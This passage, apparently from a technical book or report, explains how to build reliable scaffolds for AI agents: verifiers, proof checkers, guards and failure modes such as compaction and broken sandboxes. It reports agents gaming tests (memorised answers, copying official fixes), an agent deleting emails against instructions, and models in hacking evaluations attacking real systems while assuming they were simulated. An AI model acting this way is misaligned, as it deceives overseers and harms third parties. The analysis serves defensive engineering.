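Later theory has made the limits more exact. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) relates the loss to how well the model's tries cover the good answers and to how many right answers the verifier must reject to reject the wrong ones. Iyengar's own method estimates such quantities from a small labelled trial and uses them to choose how many tries and checks to run. On tasks it had not seen, its choices came within a point of the best available, while every fixed rule, such as "always use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points on some task.

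### Which checks are strongest

In a rough ranking of verifiers, proof checkers come first, followed by re-execution, tests, other models and finally the model that produced the output. The checks at the top compare the output with something that does not depend on any model's assessment.

*Re-execution* means doing the calculation again by another route, as LibreOffice did for Leni. The invoice scaffold could do the same at step 7 by computing the amount due from the order lines and the tax rate. Re-execution shows what the result is, but not whether the model chose the right calculation, so someone or something also has to compare the result with the request. In Leni a model did this, and Dastidar has not yet established how many of the 32 missed errors arose in that comparison.

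Tests cover only some of the cases that matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that measured success rates dropped by up to 19–29% when researchers enlarged one set of programming tests 80-fold. In another study, an automated attacker found wrong patches that would pass the tests for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems. When models wrote additional tests to close such gaps, 62% of the new tests were defective, rejecting a patch known to be correct.

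Rules that compare an answer with a key tend to err by rejecting right answers. For example, a rule may reject 1/2 when the key is 0.5. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers such rules accept are right, but they reject 7–14% of right answers. In general science, they reject 42–65% of right answers.

A model acting as judge can read answers in any form, but it lets more errors through than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of 500 mathematics problems, a model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Adding judges helps less than it seems because judges, like votes, can be wrong together. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to these problems convinced at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one made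 almost no difference on these problems, though it added as much as 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Another study in the synthesis estimates that nine leading models acting as judges are worth about two independent votes.

The model that produced the output comes last because it is likely to misread the invoice the same way twice. Leni's drop from six rescues to two is some evidence for this, and Dastidar also cites earlier research in which models corrected their own reasoning poorly without outside information.

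This ranking describes what each kind of check can achieve, but a badly built check can do worse than its rank. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to err by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones depends on what it checks and who built it. One scoring model in their survey passed only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

Checking also adds expense and delay. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured model-based checks that made a single output up to 28.9 times slower and up to 53.2 times more expensive. More checking sometimes lowered accuracy. To find out where checks matter most, they planted errors at each step of more than 100 workflows. Errors in the last step did the most damage, followed by errors in the first, while later steps often corrected errors in the middle. The invoice company should therefore probably spend the most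 on checking the first step, reading the invoice, and the last, making the payment.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that checks that every line of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, a small central program called the *kernel* does this. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes its formal statement, no matter how long or strange it is or who wrote it. A scaffold can therefore let a model try thousands of times without approaching a ceiling, which is why Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to their argument.

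The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its writer intended. Suppose a company wants a proof that its payment code always pays the exact amount due, and writes this as "the amount paid minus the amount due is zero". Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and the statement is also true of every underpayment. A model could supply a valid proof, and the company would know only that its code never overpays.

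*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a search for such mistakes in five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Automated checks produced 4,833 findings. Many problems appear in several variants and many findings need human judgement, so the total is not an error rate. For 398 findings, a machine could certify the defect, for example by producing a counterexample. One problem's formal statement included the inequality to be proved but left out the second half of the task, determining when the two sides are equal. Another problem had contradictory assumptions, which made the proof trivial because anything follows from a contradiction.

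The software around the kernel can fail too. Before version 4.20.0, one Lean command could report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community now offers a separate program that rechecks finished proofs under stricter rules.

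The best protection against a wrong statement is to have other people examine it before anyone has a proof. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read each contribution to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements led by Google DeepMind. Contributors also prove small facts about new definitions to check that they behave as intended. Automated provers then try to prove and disprove the statements, and an unexpected success usually reveals a mistake in the wording. The project has corrected 291 statements so far. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, its Lean proof used the statement already in this collection, with only technical adaptations. Similarly, the accounts department could agree on the statement for the payment code before a programmer or a model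 tries to prove it.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier's catch rate is an average over the errors the model was making when the rate was measured. Suppose a verifier catches every error except one kind, which makes up 5% of the model's errors. Its catch rate is 95%. If the model is then trained with a reward for every output that passes, errors of that kind are rewarded and others are not, so the model makes more of that kind. If they came to make up all of its errors, the catch rate would fall to zero even though the verifier had not changed. Retrying until an output passes also selects for errors the verifier misses, but less strongly.

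Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers altered a verifier so that it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with the altered verifier answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with the unaltered one. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Random errors mostly slow training down, because the model cannot cause them. Gupta and Joshi therefore conclude that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the errors.

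A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed test set can still be fooled by a model trained against it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small verifier to recognise right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The share it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But when they trained a model against the improved verifier, the model learned to fool it. The model's average score on mathematics tests peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the original verifier. Empty characters and garbled text could fool every verifier they tried that wrote out its reasoning, but one that gave only a verdict was much harder to fool.

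A company that never trains a model may still deploy one that learned to take shortcuts during the developer's training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or altering the code that grades them. In its comparison of related models, reinforcement learning was associated with a rise in shortcut-taking from 0.6% to 13.9%. Simple changes to the environment removed 88% of the shortcuts without lowering the rate of honest success.

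*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well passing tests indicate that an agent's code meets the specification on large programming tasks. The 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a specification and tests that exercise each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine these features, as the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, while a hidden test uses all three in a single query.

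Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the pass rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 43–48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but that is too broad, because an agent can also produce a gap by failing to make its features work together, without trying to game the tests. Some cases are clearly reward hacking, though. One agent, asked for a compiler, delivered 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers.

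An agent can also pass by looking up the answer instead of working it out. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs for evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test. In SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs, agents that did so usually found the official fix in the project's version history. Confirmed violations affected 24% of the compared tasks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 73% for its later Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The agents' settings differed, so these changes can't be attributed to the models alone.

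In such cases the submitted code may work, because it is the official fix, but the agent's score wrongly suggests that it can repair faults when it has no answer to copy. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Luo and colleagues had found that Fable 5 was cheating on 12 of those. They then tried to repair the tests. In their case studies, blocking the path that an agent had used was not always enough, because the same information could still be reachable by another path. They accepted a repair only after running new agents against it and examining every new pass.

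## Guards that block unsafe actions

A *guard* is a part that allows or blocks an action according to a safety rule. A verifier for the invoice agent has to establish that 4,200 euros is the right amount, but a guard can work without the right answer. The company might forbid payments to a bank account that changed within the last week, and payments above 10,000 euros without a person's approval. To apply these rules, the guard needs only the date the account last changed, the payment amount and the approval record. It will allow a payment of 420 euros to a supplier who is owed 4,200, since neither rule forbids that. It will also block a correct payment to a supplier who changed bank accounts three days ago.

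### A simple controller over a complex one

Control engineers have divided systems in this way for decades. In the *Simplex architecture*, the system normally runs under a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, and a simple, trusted controller can take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

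Sha explains this kind of guard with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. The system runs the fast program with a time limit. A small verified component lets that program rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

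A program can check directly whether a list is sorted, but it may have no way to tell whether a steering command in flight is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the aircraft would still be within its stability margin after the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and carries out all others, even if they are incorrect. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has new, complex control software and a second controller derived from the control laws of the older 747. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

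*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides such a design into a primary controller, a monitor, decision logic and a backup. The paper focuses on physical machines, but the invoice agent has the same parts. The model is the primary controller, the code that applies the two rules is the monitor and decision logic, and the clerk's queue is the backup.

Simplex is still used for machines with learned components, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases run-time protection on it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) expresses more doubt about language-model agents, because their failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. That difference probably matters less than it seems, because Simplex does not depend on why the complex part fails. One of Sha's own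 examples of an unverifiable component is a hospital patient who controls a morphine pump. The greater difficulty is that nobody can calculate a stability margin for a mailbox the way engineers can for an aircraft.

### What a guard needs

A guard works only if every action that matters passes through it, someone can state the rule it enforces, and the system has a safe alternative when the guard blocks an action.

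Security engineers call the requirement that every action pass through the guard *complete mediation*. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) applies this principle from 1970s computer security research to agents by having the model propose actions and a separate enforcement point determine which ones run. The invoice agent meets this requirement if only the payment code holds the bank credentials. The agent must also have no permission to edit the guard or the supplier records the guard reads. Sha likewise requires proof that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one.

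The guard also has to be running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the guard removes the protection. Guards for agents differ in what happens when the guard fails. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) lets the action through to avoid blocking legitimate work, while *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) blocks it. Only blocking preserves the guarantee for payments, and the company can implement it by having the payment code refuse to pay until the guard has approved the payment.

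A guard that checks one agent at a time can miss a violation. In an example from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), two agents share a budget of $100,000. Each acts within the rules, but they spend at the same moment and together exceed the budget. Sankar and colleagues' guard records each approved action before it runs, so the next check takes it into account.

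A guard's rule must be precise enough for a program to apply using the system's records. A program can apply a rule based on the date of a bank-account change, but not "pay only honest suppliers."

The invoice agent can safely leave a payment in the clerk's queue, because a short delay does little harm. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a backup controller that can keep it flying. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers need not verify the backup in advance if the system performs suitable checks while running. In one case study, the system provably prevents collisions among F-16s even though its neural networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

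An agent that writes emails meets two of the conditions easily. If it has only one tool for sending mail, every message passes through the guard, and a blocked message can stay in the drafts folder. The rule is harder to write, because a program can check the recipients, the attachments and the number of messages sent that day, but not whether a message misleads a customer. Sankar and colleagues found this limit when they tested their guard on customer-service and travel agents. Attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the guard and 30.2% with it.

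For an agent that writes code, the fallback is again simply to reject the change and keep running the old version. Mediation is harder because the finished program runs later and somewhere else, while the guard checks only the commands the agent gives as it works. A rule against code that deletes customer data would also require predicting a program's behaviour from its text, which no method can do for all programs. Even single commands can be hard to assess. Sankar and colleagues' guard blocked all calls to tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands, and these made up 13% of the calls it blocked in one set of attack tests. A more workable guard would control what the finished program can do, for example by giving it a database account without permission to delete.

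### Code, models and proofs

The simplest guard is a few lines of ordinary code. Reddy and colleagues wrote four such guards for a customer-service agent in an airline benchmark. The benchmark's booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Before each change, the guards checked the request against the booking database. One test customer gives a false booking time to get a refund. The agent handled this case correctly in at most one of 16 attempts without guards, but in all 16 with them, because the guard took the booking time from the database.

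With the small model gpt-4o-mini, the guards raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. Blocking raised success because a forbidden change left the database in the wrong state, which the benchmark counted as a failure. Nearly all the gain came from the guard on cancellations, which blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The guard on baggage changes blocked 42 requests, 40 of them legitimate, which illustrates that a guard can repeat the same error consistently if its rule is coded badly.

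A guard can also be a model that reads the proposed action and the policy. It can apply rules that no programmer could write as code, and such a guard may be the main difference between two products built on the same model. But it makes errors on every kind of rule, including simple ones. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 broke a policy in over 98% of threat episodes when it didn't have the policy, and in about 15% when the policy was in its prompt. A separate guard model trained for the task reduced this to about 8%, while an older specialised guard let through about 30%.

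Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write the guard and then try to prove the code correct. Suppose the company asks for a guard against payments to recently changed accounts. The process has five steps:

1. A model writes a short Python function that allows or denies a payment, and a formal condition that the function must meet, such as "if the account changed less than seven days ago, the result is deny".
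2. The system lists ambiguities, such as whether a corrected spelling counts as a change, and the user settles them.
3. A model writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes.
4. A program verifier tries to prove that the function always meets the condition, and any counterexample goes back to the model for another revision.
5. During operation, a model extracts the account's date of change from the agent's data, and the function allows or denies the payment.

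The proof covers the function in step 4 but not the model's other two contributions. A person has to check that the condition in step 1 is the intended one, as with a statement in Lean. If the model misreads the date in step 5, even a correct function will allow a forbidden payment.

VeriGuard made every decision correctly on a test of access to hospital databases, compared with 81% for an earlier set of hand-coded rules. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, it blocked every attack with all four models tested. Miculicich and colleagues report that no attacks were succeeding even before the step that added formal verification, so the benchmark doesn't measure what the proofs contributed. A guard that just asked a model whether each action complied also blocked every attack, but the agent then completed fewer of its legitimate tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 40%, compared with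 63% under VeriGuard.

Sankar and colleagues avoid the problem in step 5 by taking facts directly from the database. They write the rules in Lean and have proved that, for every policy, the program that applies the rules matches the rules' logical meaning. In customer-service tests, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and guarded agents carried out none. A model drafted these rules too, and people had to check and correct them.

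### What guards cost

A guard that is a few lines of code takes almost no compute. A guard that is a model adds model calls, and Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, three times each. In the plain design, the model's actions went straight to the tools. In the guarded design, the same model also wrote a plan and then checked each action against the policy. It could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in a row the last version went through anyway.

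The guarded design used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though planning accounted for part of the increase. It also slowed the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, on short tasks. With a limit of five turns, GPT-OSS-20B completed 16.0% of airline tasks without the guard and 9.3% with it. The rates were 22.7% and 20.7% with ten turns, and 22.7% and 22.0% with fifteen. GLM-4-9B needed 30 turns to reach 28.7% without the guard and 25.3% with it. In a separate retail trial with GPT-OSS-20B, success stopped rising at 30 turns.

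The guard's benefit was small. Sah and colleagues report that it intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the guarded agent completed no more than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule in any setting. Most violations were invented identifiers, such as a made-up name and postcode used to look up an account, and these appeared in 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. The guard's prompt told it to approve every lookup, so it had no basis for stopping them. The guard failed more because it wasn't given the right rule than because of a limit on guards in general.

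Sah and colleagues also conclude that agents seldom recover after a block. In the guarded design, GPT-OSS-20B still completed the task in 21% of airline episodes with an intervention and 17% of retail ones, while GLM-4-9B did so in 24% and 6%. But these agents rarely succeeded even without a block. Across the two designs with a checking step, success was 21.3% in episodes with no rejection or tool error and 18.7% in episodes with rejections but no tool errors. The paper reports near-zero recovery from safety rejections in retail, but for GPT-OSS-20B that figure is based on three cases.

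What the agent receives after a block makes a large difference. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
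| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

When VeriGuard simply blocked actions, it did no better than the model guard's 40%, so its advantage over that guard may come largely from how it responds to unsafe actions. Explanations also helped in Sankar and colleagues' tests, though less. Agents later met the missing requirement for 9.1% of denied actions when the guard explained its refusal, and for 5.5% when it didn't. Some of those actions should never have gone ahead, so a low figure is not necessarily bad. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with the guard and explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

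How strict guards should be depends on the model. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to design a separate set of guards and safety instructions for each of 15 combinations of model and field of use. On tasks held back from the search, the success rate of harmful requests made directly by the user fell from 50.9% to 12.6%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agent reads fell from 40.4% to 7.4%. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 83.1% to 79.8%.

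Li and colleagues compared these tailored designs with fixed guards, including Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. The results for two of the models show how differently one guard can perform:

| Model and guard | Legitimate tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6, no guard | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Progent | 56.7% | 1.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, tailored | 81.1% | 1.0% |
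| DeepSeek V4-Flash, no guard | 91.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, Progent | 54.4% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, tailored | 82.2% | 32.4% |

With DeepSeek V4-Flash, Progent's restrictions stopped most of the attacks. With Sonnet 4.6, which already refused nearly all of them, the same restrictions lowered usefulness by 28 points and added no protection against direct attacks. The search gave Sonnet light guards that mostly supported its own judgement, and gave weaker models more checks in code. It also removed guards that had no effect. One general safety instruction lowered usefulness by ten points without stopping any attack that other checks missed.

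Whether a false block matters depends on what happens next. Suppose 200 invoices a year come from suppliers with recently changed accounts, and one is fraudulent. The company's rule holds 199 genuine payments to stop that one, a worse ratio than the faulty baggage guard's. But each false block leads only to a phone call or a few days' delay, which the company may gladly accept.

### Why a small guard can be assured

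The case for relying on a guard is that someone can show it to be dependable even though nobody can do this for the model. For any particular harm, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent can cause the harm only through actions that pass through the guard.
2. The rule forbids every action that would cause the harm.
3. The guard's code blocks every action that the rule forbids, provided that the facts it receives are true.
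4. Those facts are true.
5. Blocking an action does no unacceptable harm.

The harm will therefore not occur, whatever the model proposes. No premise is about the model's accuracy, so the company could replace the model and the argument would still hold, although the guard might then block actions far more or far less often.

The guard's small size mainly makes the premise about its code easier to check. A programmer can read the invoice company's two rules in minutes and test them with values above and below each limit. Sankar and colleagues' rules for 43 tools in three customer-service domains take 583 lines.

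The other premises need different evidence. A review of credentials and permissions can show whether the agent has another way to pay. Whether the guard receives true facts depends on the company's records and on keeping models out of the path between those records and the guard. Sankar and colleagues' experiment had a weakness here because a model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a change, so its mistakes could record consent that the customer never gave.

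The premise most open to criticism is that the rule covers the harm. Many harms have no definition that a program can apply. A genuine supplier could bill an ordinary amount for work it never did and request payment to its usual account, and neither of the company's rules would stop the payment. Reddy and colleagues accept that their method does not extend to policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement. Sankar and colleagues wrote rules only for the parts of each written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A proof about the guard may therefore give people false confidence about harms that the rule does not cover.

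A rule can limit a harm without defining it. Sha's aircraft guard has a boundary within which a bad command is survivable, but no definition of a good command. Similarly, a cap of 50,000 euros a day on payments without approval limits what fraud can cost in a day without identifying the fraud. Li and colleagues' guards often work this way. When a hidden instruction turned a user's order to buy shares into a sale, the guard did not detect the instruction but blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

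This reply is sound where harm grows with something a program can measure, such as money or the number of recipients, and where the limit leaves the agent able to work. The second condition failed in one set of Sankar and colleagues' tests, where the guard let agents in seven fields read records but not change them. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the guard did not reduce the agents' success on them.

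Limiting an agent's tools does not prevent harm from the text it writes. An agent that answers patients' questions can do serious harm with one wrong sentence. In the same tests, five kinds of direct attack on medical agents, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, still succeeded 21–37% of the time with the guard in place. For such an agent, the remaining options are a model guard with a measured error rate or a person who approves each answer.

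## How scaffolds fail

Retries, checks and guards make a system dependable only while they themselves work. A scaffold can fail while the model inside it performs as before, often with no error message. The result then looks like an ordinary success or refusal, and people may take weeks to notice the failure.

### Lost state

At each turn the scaffold has to send the model everything it needs, including the model's own earlier reasoning. In spring 2026 a bug in Claude Code stopped this from happening for some users. Complaints that the agent had become worse had been arriving since early March. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model:

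| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to a session | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | 3% drop on one evaluation |

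The API, which other companies' programs use to call the same models directly, was unaffected, so a customer who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

The second change was meant to clear older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. By then the cached copy of the conversation had expired, so a shorter history would save money. Instead, the code cleared older reasoning at every later turn too, keeping only the latest block. The agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The missing text also made the cache useless on later calls, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

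The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in stale sessions. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code with access to the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

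Tests of the first change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic misjudged which of these users cared about more. The length limit was a prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing revealed no harm from it. Engineers found the 3% drop, which affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

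Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and it restricts instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that might make the agent less intelligent go through a longer trial and reach users gradually.

### Lost instructions

Scaffolds also discard text on purpose. When a long session nears the limit of what the model can take in, most agents use *compaction*, in which a model summarises the session and the scaffold replaces the history with the summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent no longer has it.

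In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described losing an instruction through compaction. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes her account on his weblog. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent then started deleting emails. It continued despite several messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the case only as an attempted deletion that Yue reported. The explanation that compaction removed her instruction is also Yue's, though a later experiment makes it plausible.

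In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept an instruction like Yue's in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

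Frontier models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the scaffold explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that drops out doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

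Benchmark scores barely register this loss. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task performance was much the same whether compaction came early or late, because the agent can reread its own files to find out what it has built. A prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' statements about what to build but 37% of their statements about what to leave alone. (Salle and colleagues do not blame compaction for the cheating they saw, which began before the first summary.)

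Overall, the summaries of those real sessions kept 81% of users' requirements, while Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%. Their tests used mostly smaller models and planted each instruction in a long conversation about other things, so 17% is probably too low for a leading product. When they added a separate component that extracted the user's standing instructions and attached them to every summary, retention rose above 90%.

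If an instruction is important enough, it should be enforced in code so that it doesn't depend on a summary. Compaction can't remove the invoice company's hold on payments to new accounts, because the hold is code. Yue's inbox would have been safer if the delete command itself had required her confirmation.

### Ambiguous results

When the invoice agent's database query timed out, the scaffold sent it again, which was harmless because reading a record twice changes nothing. If the confirmation of a payment times out, the bank may already have paid, so sending the payment again could pay the invoice twice. Engineers call an operation *atomic* if it either takes full effect or has none. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) extends the term to require a reply that accurately shows which happened, a standard many real tools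 don't meet.

Suppose the bank's confirmation goes missing after one payment in 1,000. A scaffold that then pays again would make ten double payments in 10,000 invoices, ten times the limit in the company's assurance case, even if the model never made a mistake. The replay of 30,000 old invoices would not have revealed the problem unless it simulated lost confirmations.

The remedy in the August 2026 paper is to check before retrying. After an unclear result, the scaffold waits briefly and checks the records. If the action took effect, the scaffold moves on. If it did not, the scaffold repeats the request with the same *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and carry out the request only once. If the records don't show whether the action took effect, the scaffold waits and checks again. The invoice company could build the key from the supplier and the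 invoice number.

In 300 simulated runs with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, Mansoor and colleagues compared retrying an action directly with first checking whether it had already gone through. The agents either activated a customer's account and sent a single welcome message, or recorded an invoice. At the highest fault rate, agents that retried directly duplicated an action in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. Checking first reduced both figures to 20%. At the lowest fault rate, it reduced duplicates from 20% of customer runs and 32% of invoice runs to none. Measuring only success would miss much of the problem, because even at the highest fault rate, direct retries brought the invoice task to the right final state in 96% of runs.

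The comparison exaggerates the remedy's benefit, because the baseline agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out the key. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. In a separate trial, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for an agent that checked and then retried. Chance could explain that difference, but not retrying is still attractive for payments, because records can lag and a payment that seems to be missing may appear a minute later. If the records do not confirm a payment, the scaffold can leave the invoice to the clerk.

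A reply that looks clear can also be misleading. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), when tools failed silently and returned empty results, agents reported that there was "no data" in 56.6% of cases. If the search for earlier payments fails this way at step 6 of the invoice task, the agent will conclude that nobody has paid the invoice, and it could be paid twice. The scaffold has to give the model different messages for a search that found nothing and a search that did not run.

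### False isolation

People often rely on a sandbox when they do not yet trust the agent inside it. Anthropic does this when testing how well its models can hack. In a typical test, the model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model runs without the safeguards used in released products, to show what it can do. The sandbox therefore has to contain any attack the model attempts.

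Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which the prompts said there was no internet access when there was. The error came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time of publication, and neither had noticed the break-in. A later search found a fourth incident, from January.

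In September, Anthropic followed this with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines how the models treated signs that their surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't, and published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same session, it usually carried on.

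Anthropic's July report called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The September assessment attributes much more of the failure to the models. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 session to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. New copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single results from the session, out of context, were also much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

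The two readings are compatible. Anthropic still believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents, and a model that stopped at the first good evidence would have prevented most of the harm. The misconfiguration opened a path to the internet and also made the prompt false, which gave the models a reason to dismiss what they found. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

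Testing every route to the internet before the runs, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped expose the fault earlier. The invoice company could run an equivalent test by trying to pay a dummy account from inside the agent's sandbox without going through the payment code. If the attempt fails, that is stronger evidence that the agent can't bypass the code than a configuration file that forbids such payments.

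### Common-cause failure

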